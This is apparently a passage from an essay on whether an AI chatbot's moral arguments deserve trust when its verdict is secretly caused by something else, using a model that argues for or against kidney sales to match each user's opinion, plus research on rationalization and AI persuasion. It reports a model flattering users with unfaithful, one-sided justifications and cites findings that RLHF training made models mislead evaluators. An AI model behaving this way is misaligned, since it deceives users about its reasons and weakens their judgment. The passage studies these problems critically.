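
Premise 3, that there is no other moral difference, is a claim of completeness. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of failed counterexamples can prove it. When mathematicians prove something for even numbers and then for odd numbers, they can also prove that every whole number is one or the other, but nobody has a proven list of all the ways two acts can differ morally. A reader can go through the differences that critics of organ markets have proposed, and each objection that fails makes premise 3 more credible. How much more depends on how thorough the search was, which a reader can't tell from the argument's text.

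### Weighing arguments

Many moral arguments are *weighing arguments*, in which a person lists considerations for and against an act and concludes on balance, without claiming that the conclusion strictly follows. Babic and colleagues describe John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. The blood donation van is visiting his university, the service tests all donations and tells donors if they are infected, and going to the doctor would be a nuisance. He decides to give blood. Everything he tells himself is true, and donating is an effective way to find out whether he is infected. But he leaves out the danger to patients who might receive his blood, and including it tips the balance in favour of going to the doctor.

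An omitted consideration can therefore overturn a weighing argument in a way that it can't overturn a proof. Suppose an argument lists two considerations in favour of a conclusion, with weights of 3 and 2, and one against, with a weight of 1. The total is 4 in favour. A single omitted consideration against the conclusion, with a weight of 6, would reverse it, although every item on the list would still be true and correctly weighted. Real moral considerations don't come with numerical weights, so readers can also disagree about the weights when they agree about the list.

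The model could have argued for kidney sales by saying that a sale could save a patient's life, that the seller needs the money and understands the danger, that the operation carries a small risk, and that the benefits outweigh the risk. This list omits exploitation. A careful reader could confirm every point on it and still be misled, because people tend to assume that a list of considerations includes the important ones. Adding a premise that nothing else matters enough to change the balance would make the argument valid, but that premise would be as hard to check as premise 3.

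On the merits view, an argument is flawed if it omits a relevant consideration, but not if it omits what caused the model to make it. Leaving out the user's opinion doesn't weaken the case for kidney sales, because that opinion was never a reason for or against them. Leaving out exploitation, however, may make a bad case look good. This distinction is correct but incomplete, because a reader who examines only what the model wrote can't detect either omission, and a biased source may well leave out considerations because of its bias.

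Yudkowsky acknowledges that good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence they did consider doesn't remove this advantage. In a comment on the post, he gives global warming as a topic on which people should not try to rely on argument instead of authority. So many observations bear on it, he says, that someone who checks the evidence alone will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right expert. The approximation P(C | A, S) ≈ P(C | A) is therefore very good for a proof but can be poor for a weighing argument, even when the reader has confirmed every statement in it.

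A reader can reduce this problem by asking for more considerations. Galatolo and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophers, favour a "Socratic" assistant that supplies the considerations people need to reach their own decisions. The flattering model did this badly for each user, but its two replies together contained the comparison with dangerous jobs and the objection from exploitation. Someone who read both replies would have a better basis for judging kidney sales than either user had, and could ignore both verdicts.

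## The case that a hidden cause weakens the argument

The trust view starts from ordinary readers, who check only part of an argument and misjudge some of what they check. How much they should rely on an argument depends partly on how it was produced, and an unfaithful justification misleads them about that. The merits view is strongest for a reader who checks every premise and makes no mistakes.

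Schwitzgebel and Ellis make this case most fully. They write about people, especially their fellow philosophers, but most of their argument also applies to chatbots.

### How a motive shapes an argument

On one definition, a person rationalizes when an unmentioned factor that makes them favour a conclusion also biases how they look for justifications and assess the ones they find. The person must believe, at least weakly and for the moment, that their reasons support the conclusion, so a deliberate lie is not a rationalization.

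In the newspaper case, Dana's wish to keep the money lowers her standards so far that a few wet newspapers seem to her to justify keeping it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two diagnostic questions, which can be used as tests. Someone's reasoning meets Test A if they would have been about as confident in their conclusion without these justifications. It meets Test B if they would not have thought the justifications good enough without a preference for that conclusion.

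Dana's reasoning probably meets both. If the papers had been dry, she would have found some other complaint, and she would not have accepted such excuses from another customer.

The kidney experiment is close to Test B applied to a model, since the model accepted premise 3 only when the user approved of kidney sales. A researcher could run Test A by telling the model not to mention dangerous jobs. If the model still answered yes to the approving user but gave a different reason, its verdict did not depend on the comparison with those jobs. It is unclear whether a model can believe its reasons in the way the definition requires, but a reader has the same problem if the model only behaves as though it believes them.

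A person can search for evidence in a biased way without rationalizing. Suppose the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to people's lives. A reader who is sure the study has a flaw looks for one, and soon decides that healthier people probably ended up in the ice-cream group. The reader started with a conclusion and accepted little evidence for it, but the initial suspicion was reasonable, so no distorting factor drove the search.

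Distortion can be hard to see even in a small experiment. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 study by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner, who asked people to assess college applicants and then rank the importance of test scores and grades. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rank test scores higher when a Black applicant had poor scores and excellent grades, and to rank grades higher when a Black applicant had high scores and mediocre grades.

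Either ranking is defensible, and someone who saw only one would find no mistake in it. A hidden cause can therefore affect a weighing argument by changing the weights, without adding a false statement for a reader to catch.

### Does only the quality of the argument matter?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant some force to a defence that amounts to the merits view, but think the drawbacks are greater. On this defence, it doesn't matter why a philosopher holds a position, as long as the arguments are good. Colleagues will refute the bad arguments, and the good ones will survive, as the ring structure of benzene survived its origin in a dream. A community may even benefit from stubborn advocates who make the best case they can for unpopular theories.

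One problem is overconfidence. Someone who gathers and assesses evidence in a biased way may end up with a false belief. Even if the evidence does favour their conclusion, they are likely to hold it more firmly than they should, which is dangerous when they are deciding whether to convict a defendant or do something morally questionable. A user who leaned toward approving of kidney sales will probably feel surer after reading three tidy premises in favour. But the model would have written an equally tidy argument for a user who leaned the other way, so either user should become surer only because of what they can confirm in the argument, not because the model produced one.

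Rationalization also blocks criticism. When people give their real reasons, a critic can attack either the conclusion or the grounds for believing it. For example, a critic who doesn't know whether the stock market will rise tomorrow can still point out that "some guy on TV" saying so is a poor reason to think it will. If that was the believer's real reason, the criticism ought to change their mind, whereas a rationalizer who loses the argument just looks for another argument for the same conclusion.

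Suppose a critic convinces the model that the operation is much more dangerous than premise 2 implies. Because the user still approves, the model might then defend the same verdict by appealing to the seller's right to control their own body. The critic has refuted one argument but hasn't addressed the verdict's actual basis, the user's approval, which would have been easy to refute if the model had stated it.

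A supporter of the merits view can reply that refuting a bad argument is progress, whether or not the speaker gives in. That is true for an onlooker who wants to know about kidneys. However, the critic may need an afternoon with the medical literature to refute each argument, while the model can write a replacement in seconds.

A hidden cause also makes self-criticism less effective. People who reflect on their stated reasons may find them weak, but they are likely to keep the belief if those reasons were never what convinced them. A user who adopts the model's premises to defend an opinion they already held can examine those premises without examining the opinion itself.

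Schwitzgebel and Ellis also argue that rationalization spreads distrust, because people notice it more readily in others than in themselves. In their example, Sara sees that Camila is rationalizing and becomes wary of her. Camila doesn't notice her own rationalizing and thinks Sara is the one doing it, which makes Sara warier still. Both misjudge how much they could learn from each other. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also point out that being quick to accuse others of rationalizing can itself be a way of rationalizing one's dismissal of their views, a warning that applies to supporters of the trust view too.

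Schwitzgebel and Ellis's most direct reply to the merits view is that the quality of moral and philosophical reasoning is hard to judge. They doubt that a community full of rationalizers would reject only the bad arguments, especially if its members' biases tend to favour the same conclusions. Immanuel Kant, for example, argued that women and servants should not vote because their existence was "only inherence". Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that sexism and class prejudice led him to such conclusions, though they admit that this is speculation. Readers who shared those prejudices would have had difficulty noticing that the argument was poor.

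Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers were as prone as other people to judge moral dilemmas differently depending on the order they read them in. Afterwards, they were also at least as likely to endorse general principles that made those manipulated judgments look consistent.

A rationalized conclusion can also later mislead people who reason honestly. Dana later sees a man called Julio keep extra change that a café worker gave him. She remembers deciding that it was fine to keep hers, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that Julio may keep his. She has nothing to gain this time, and her inference is reasonable given what she believes. Similarly, a user who accepted the kidney argument may forget where that conclusion came from and later infer in good faith that other organ sales are permissible.

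### Bent judgments of plausibility

Hilary Kornblith's essay *Distrusting Reason*, first published in 1999, helps to explain why a skilled rationalizer is hard to catch. In a passage that Schwitzgebel and Ellis quote, Kornblith observes that "many arguments involve subtle appeals to plausibility", and that a rationalizer's motive affects what seems plausible to them. A rationalizer can therefore go wrong without making a logical error, just by finding a doubtful premise reasonable or an objection unimpressive.

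Premise 3 of the kidney argument depends on judgments of this kind. A poor man who takes a dangerous diving job may also have few other choices, and thoughtful people disagree about whether a kidney buyer exploits a seller any more than an employer exploits the diver. Someone who wants the sale to be permissible will tend to find the two cases alike.

Small distortions in the steps of an argument can add up. Suppose an argument relies on six independent judgments, and an unbiased person would give each an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A slightly biased person who gives each a 90 percent chance gets 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, and concludes that the argument is more likely than not to succeed. No single step looks unreasonable, so a critic who checks the steps one at a time may never find out why the two people disagree.

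Kornblith assumes that greater intelligence makes people more disposed to distort their reasoning. Adler (2006), in *Confidence in Argument*, objects that it may only make them better at it. Adler also cites a finding by the psychologist Keith Stanovich that people with higher test scores are more likely to judge arguments independently of what they already believe. The evidence has since become more mixed. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a 2013 review by Stanovich and colleagues, which found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence.

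But the trust view requires only that clever people's rationalizations are harder to detect than other people's, not that they are more common. Similarly, if something such as training on users' ratings makes a language model flatter people, its skill at writing arguments will help hide the flattery, even though the skill didn't cause it.

Adler's other criticism is that the distorting interests Kornblith has in mind would affect only an extraordinarily narrow range of issues. For example, when we see Jim walk into an ice cream shop, we assume that he wants ice cream, and we are nearly always right. This is a fair objection to distrusting reasoning in general, but it is less reassuring about organ markets, where people care about the answer and are hard to prove wrong.

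Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, also objects that Kornblith's later work attacks the reliability of individual reflection but neglects reflection with other people. Another person may well notice what someone's own motives lead them to miss. A chatbot could do this too, but not if it first adopts the user's opinion. The user would then feel they were consulting someone else when the chatbot was restating their own bias in better prose.

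### A source that starts from its conclusion

A biased source can mislead people without distorting anyone's sense of what is plausible, by choosing which truths to report. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs are imperfect evidence of which box it is in. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a "clever arguer". The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then lists above it every sign in favour of box B and none in favour of box A.

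Everything above the arguer's last line may be true, but he chose his conclusion because of the owners' bids and would have written the opposite if the other owner had paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who lists the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes an estimate at the bottom. The inquirer's last line is evidence about the diamond because it depends on the signs, whereas the arguer's is evidence about who bid more. In the kidney case, the user's opinion takes the place of the winning bid.

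The listener still has to decide what to make of the blue stamp, which really is on box B. Yudkowsky addresses this with a simpler example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, published the next day. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

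Zack Davis works out the probabilities in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so each head doubles the odds that it does, and each tail halves them. If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever the results, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. The same true report therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

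A listener who knows the rule can correct for it, but one who is wrong about the rule may be badly misled. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". On the trust view, this is a reason to object to unfaithfulness in particular, and not just to bias. Suppose the model had begun, "You seem to favour kidney sales, so here is the best case for them." The three premises would have been just as one-sided, but the user would have known to ask for the other side. By presenting the premises as the reasons for its verdict, the model implied that it had considered both sides and chosen one.

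Ignoring everything a selective source reports would still be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any evidence they dislike. People who already know a dispute well usually know the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to assume that a selective opponent has left out more of them, and they should take the opponent's points at face value. Selection is most dangerous for people who are new to a question and hear only one side, and many people who ask a chatbot a moral question are in that position.

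Hearing from opposed advocates helps. Courts rely on either the prosecution or the defence having a motive to present each piece of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. Many real questions, though, have more than two possible answers. Someone who read both of the model's replies about kidneys would find a case for sales and a case against them, but perhaps nothing about reimbursing donors for lost wages while keeping sales illegal.

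According to *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023), the quality of a clever arguer's case is also some evidence about whether the claim is true. For many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case, so a convincing case suggests that the claim is true. How strongly it suggests this depends on how often listeners find bad arguments convincing.

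### Two sources and a fallible reader

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Source A's arguments are sound 70 percent of the time, and source B's 40 percent of the time. Readers examine each argument and pass the ones they judge to be sound. They pass 90 percent of the sound arguments from either source. They also pass some unsound ones: 20 percent of A's, but 50 percent of B's, because B writes more persuasively. Out of 1,000 arguments from each source, the results are:

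| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 700 | 400 |
| Sound arguments that readers pass | 630 | 360 |
| Unsound arguments | 300 | 600 |
| Unsound arguments that readers pass | 60 | 300 |
| Chance that an argument is sound if readers pass it | 630/690 ≈ 0.91 | 360/660 ≈ 0.55 |

A reader who has checked an argument and found nothing wrong should therefore be fairly confident in it if it came from A, but not much more than 50 percent confident if it came from B. Readers are unlikely to notice this difference, because they pass nearly the same share of arguments from each source, 69 percent from A and 66 percent from B.

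B's figure is lower for two reasons, which together reduce the probability much more than either would alone. If B's unsound arguments were no more persuasive than A's, B's probability would be 0.75. If A kept its 70 percent but its unsound arguments became as persuasive as B's, A's probability would be 0.81.

The source makes no difference if readers never pass an unsound argument. Both probabilities are then 1, and the merits view is right. A proof checked by Lean comes close to this case. At the other extreme, suppose readers passed 90 percent of B's unsound arguments as well as 90 percent of its sound ones. The probability that an argument they passed is sound would be 0.40, the same as before they read it. Scott Alexander describes this situation in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He argues that if he knows false arguments about the early Bronze Age sound as convincing to him as true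 ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument is and keep his original opinion.

Yudkowsky's claim that an argument screens off its author's authority is consistent with this, because he was describing a listener who fully understands the argument. A listener who has only checked the argument and thought it seemed fine has weaker evidence, so facts about the source can still matter.

The calculation also gives the merits view some support. If readers checked B's arguments so carefully that they passed only 10 percent of the unsound ones, the probability that an argument they passed was sound would rise from 0.55 to 0.86. Checking this carefully may be a better use of their time than investigating B. But readers have to know that B's arguments need the extra care, and an unfaithful justification conceals this.

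The flipped verdict limits how often the kidney model's arguments can be sound. At most one of its two opposite arguments can be sound, so if half its users approve of kidney sales and half disapprove, at most 50 percent of the arguments it gives them are sound, however well it writes. Experiments on persuasion would have to measure how often readers judge a model's unsound moral arguments to be sound. The figure of 0.55 is the probability that the argument is sound, not that its conclusion is true.

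### When the hidden cause is reliable

Unfaithfulness alone does not show that a source resembles B, because the hidden cause of a verdict may be a good guide to the truth. Most people are certain that a surgeon may not kill an unwilling person and use the organs to save five others. They may have trouble saying why, and if their first argument fails, they can reasonably keep the conviction and look for another argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept such reasoning when the person has good grounds for trusting the intuition. They don't count it as rationalization, because justified trust in an intuition is not a distorting factor.

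*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, says that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it, and then check that reasoning and repair or discard whatever is defective. Bias does harm during the checking, when people stop too soon after finding a flattering argument, or keep repairing the case for the conclusion they favour without doing the same for the alternatives.

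In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people's instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that deliberate reasoning can't access. When people act and then construct beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, they may be putting some of that information into a form they can reason with. For example, someone who has always felt uneasy about lending money to a friend might later work out that the friend never mentions old debts.

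*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalization might give access to intuitions, but argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that it is mostly right on average. It also argues that rationalization probably isn't useful in many important applications. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) objects that rationalization adds errors to the picture of the world people use to plan. The disagreement is partly about words, because Cushman calls any after-the-fact reconstruction of one's reasons a rationalization, whereas Schwitzgebel and Ellis reserve the term for cases with a distorting factor.

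How much a failed faithfulness test should worry a reader depends on what produced the verdict. If researchers cut a model's reasoning short and find that its verdict was fixed from the start, they learn that the written reasons came after the verdict, but not what caused it. The cause might have been something like a sound intuition, acquired from a great deal of thoughtful moral writing. A test with a planted hint is more informative because the researchers know the hidden cause. If the hint is the user's opinion, they also know that it has no bearing on whether kidney sales are permissible.

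In *Social Prerequisites for the Proper Function of Individual Reason*, Kornblith notes that a psychological process may be reliable in one environment and quite unreliable in another. A model might give good moral verdicts when users don't state their opinions but poor ones when they do. The reader of a justification would then need to know which kind of conversation produced it.

### People do the same

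People, like chatbots, sometimes give reasons that didn't move them. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's studies of *moral dumbfounding*, participants read about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. According to Haidt, only about 20 percent of participants thought this was acceptable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how a typical participant defends the majority view. She mentions birth defects, and the interviewer reminds her that the siblings used birth control. She then suggests that the sex will harm their relationship, and the interviewer reminds her that it didn't. Eventually she says that she can't explain why it is wrong but just knows that it is.

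Haidt concludes that disgust drives the judgment and that the reasons come afterwards. The participants' behaviour fits Test A, since they lose one justification after another and stay about as confident. But Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found in 2015 that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow. If so, harm may have been their real reason, and the interviewer only stopped them from using it. People can also condemn an act as reckless even if it turns out well, as they might if two siblings played Russian roulette and survived.

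Experiments on *choice blindness* avoid this difficulty because the researchers know what the participant originally chose. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

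Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a paper survey and asked them to rate how much they agreed with moral statements, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, and asked participants to explain their answers. 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those arguments can't have produced the original ratings. But some participants may not have had a firm opinion to begin with, or may have changed their minds when they read the new wording.

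Much of Kornblith's scepticism comes from an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. A review of his collection, *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, describes how shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They were more than three times as likely to pick the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Most cited the look or feel of the fabric. Apparently none gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

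The reviewer gives several reasons for caution. Other experiments have not always found a preference for the rightmost item. Wilson and Nisbett later suggested that shoppers favoured the pair they had examined last, which they remembered best. If so, that pair may really have seemed a little softer, and the shoppers may have been reporting their impression honestly. Another critic, Tom Stafford, thinks it could be rational to give an implausible answer when a psychologist asks which of several identical things you prefer.

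Even with these doubts, the experiments make it hard to claim that chatbots give unfaithful reasons but people do not. A reader who discounts a model's argument for being unfaithful, but trusts a newspaper columnist's unquestioningly, needs to explain why the two differ. Removing this double standard would not make the model's arguments any more likely to be sound. If people's hidden motives distort their arguments as much as the user's opinion distorts the model's, readers should rely less on both.

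One difference is that people's biases often conflict. Someone who favours kidney sales will eventually meet a colleague or relative who opposes them and rationalizes in the other direction. Schwitzgebel and Ellis recommend writing in dialogue with a respected opponent for a similar reason. The flattering model shares each user's existing bias, so talking to it longer doesn't help correct that bias.

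People also sometimes accept moral arguments that they would rather not accept. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of philosophers whom Peter Singer has convinced that well-off people should donate most of their wealth to charity. Most of them presumably wanted to go on enjoying their iPhones and restaurant meals, so the argument explains their change of mind better than that wish, which can't explain it. The kidney model never disagreed with anyone, but a model that sometimes told users what they didn't want to hear, for reasons that held up when other users asked, would provide similar evidence that its reasons influenced its answers.

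## Whether readers can tell a sound moral argument from a persuasive one

The merits view works only for readers who can tell good arguments from bad ones. Testing this ability directly would require a set of moral arguments that everyone agreed were sound or unsound, and no such set exists. Researchers have instead measured how much a model's moral arguments change people's minds and how highly people rate them. This evidence is indirect, but much of it suggests that people pay less attention to the reasons than the merits view requires.

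### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They varied only the wording of the question, but some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed these answers to people facing the same kind of dilemma. According to the journal version, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, they recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. The advice influenced these people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because they all remembered the advice correctly.

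Most participants didn't notice the influence. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a press summary, reports that 80 percent said the advice had not affected their answers. But the answers they said they would have given without the advice also tended to agree with it.

In a second, pre-registered experiment with 1,269 people, the same researchers gave some participants a bare recommendation about a dilemma and others the recommendation with a short justification. The preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that people found the justified advice more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Another possible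 reason is that a short justification for saving five lives contains little that people hadn't already thought of.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the last of three experiments, 663 people in Britain rated what the seller should do on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model, and then read its advice to take the selfish option. One group got sensible-sounding reasons, for example that the uncle would probably understand. Another got the recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. The third got absurd reasons, for example that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

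The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points toward keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that reasons have no effect. The groups that got sensible reasons or none moved by 8.4 points on average, so the people who got reasons must have moved by roughly 10. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points. The reasons were also rather weak, so people who weren't swayed by the thought that the uncle would understand may have judged them correctly. But that doesn't explain why people moved toward a recommendation that came with no reasons.

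The backfiring shows that readers catch some bad arguments, but an unsound argument from a capable model is unlikely to include a claim as obviously absurd as sentient laptops. If the kidney argument is unsound, premise 3 probably omits a moral difference, which readers would not find through a quick check for absurdity.

### Ratings and labels

Other experiments asked people how good a model's moral reasoning was. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 online evaluators rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

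Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison that included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Without knowing who had written what, participants preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57 percent of choices. The experts preferred it in 55.5 percent, and although there were too few of them to rule out chance, they didn't generally find the model's advice worse. But participants were asked which advice was more *useful*, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the choices reflected the writing as well as the substance.

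Readers may prefer GPT-4's moral reasoning largely because it is well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them which came from people and which from GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including intelligence and trustworthiness, according to the Neuroscience News article *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, notes that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style.

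A model's apparent confidence doesn't help readers much in judging its argument either. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four models choices such as whether a company should spend its budget on worker safety or on reducing pollution. People usually find a choice between two important values like these harder than a choice between a better salary and a shorter commute. Over 60 trials, the models rated the two kinds of choice about equally difficult, and they were more decisive than people are when important values conflict.

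Readers can trust a source less and still find its advice just as persuasive. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people read advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice was equally persuasive under both labels. In the second experiment, with 490 people, some participants first saw the chatbot give useless advice, such as suggesting interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants trusted the chatbot less, but its later advice about a moral dilemma influenced them just as much.

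These two results suggest that people ignored the source and responded to the advice itself, which a supporter of the merits view might welcome. But the third experiment suggests that they weren't responding much to the reasons either, so they may have ignored the evidence that supporters of each view consider important.

In other studies the label did matter. When Meincke and colleagues told people which advice came from AI, the share of choices favouring that advice fell from 53.7 to 46.8 percent, though the advice itself was the same. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had people guess whether a person or a GPT-3.5 model had written justifications for answers to dilemmas. They guessed correctly 64 to 71 percent of the time, and tended to agree less with answers they believed came from AI, whoever had written them. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the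 disagreement, since participants may have attributed arguments to AI because they already disliked them.

On the trust view, readers should rely less on a source when there is evidence of a specific defect, such as the flipped verdict. This doesn't justify discounting everything a machine writes, which would also lead readers to underrate its good arguments.

### Persuading people in either direction

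If an argument persuades people because it is sound, it should be harder to persuade them of the opposite. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models can persuade many people to accept either position.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Participants gave a judgment and then read an argument for the opposite side written by ChatGPT. About 32 percent reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37 percent in the footbridge version. People were more likely to reverse if they had been less confident or had found the question difficult, but their general trust in AI made no difference.

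Some participants may have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. Every participant received a counterargument, so there was no comparison group to test this. It can also be reasonable for people to change their minds about a hard question after hearing a consideration they had missed. But if these dilemmas have right answers, a model that always argues against the reader's first judgment will move some people away from them.

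Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested longer conversations. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and rules and one that reasoned from consequences. After a baseline test, they randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one version or the other. Each group moved toward its chatbot's moral theory. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences, which are large differences by the standards of psychology. Two weeks later, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

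People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so chance determined which theory they moved toward. This is about the clearest evidence that a model can persuade people of a moral view whether or not it is right. However, the people who talked to the rule-following chatbot did not become less inclined to weigh consequences, and those who talked to the other chatbot did not become less inclined to follow rules. Each chatbot may have taught its users to appreciate considerations they had neglected. If so, the chatbots' reasons might have been good but one-sided, like those in a weighing argument that omits opposing considerations.

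These studies used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models probably write more convincing arguments, but the studies can't show whether those arguments are also sound more often.

### Factual and political claims

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure how often people accept a bad argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's ratings. Participants had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions or programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

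This result is two years old and comes from smaller models than those in use today, but it shows how a source can become like the more persuasive one in the two-source calculation without anyone intending it. If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones in the time they have, training a model on their ratings rewards whatever convinces them. This problem seems at least as likely with moral questions, though Wen and colleagues did not test any.

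Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Political arguments often include moral premises too, but the researchers could check only the factual claims. In the kidney example, the loss of accuracy is a reason to look up the death rate in premise 2, but it has little bearing on premise 3.

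Hearing the other side can help readers judge an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In a debate about kidney sales, each side can point out what the other has omitted, but they have no agreed text to quote, so I expect a smaller benefit.

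### Running an argument backwards

Some readers check an argument carefully, find no flaw, and still think the conclusion is wrong. This may look like stubbornness, but it can be reasonable. Anyone who accepts that an argument is valid but is sure that its conclusion is false can infer that at least one premise is false. The kidney argument run backwards looks like this:

1. Selling a kidney is not permissible.
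2. Adults may accept bodily risk for pay, up to the level of risk in jobs that society allows, unless some other moral difference tells against it.
3. Selling a kidney is no riskier than such jobs.

Therefore, there is some other moral difference between selling a kidney and doing such a job.

This argument is also valid. To choose between the two, a reader has to decide whether it is more plausible that kidney sales are wrong or that there is no other moral difference.

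Probabilities make the conflict clearer. The conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as the premises all being true together:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1 and premise 2 and premise 3)

Suppose a reader gives each of the original premises a 90 percent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If the reader also thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that selling a kidney is permissible, these opinions are inconsistent. The reader must become more confident in the conclusion, less confident in the premises, or both, but logic doesn't determine which.

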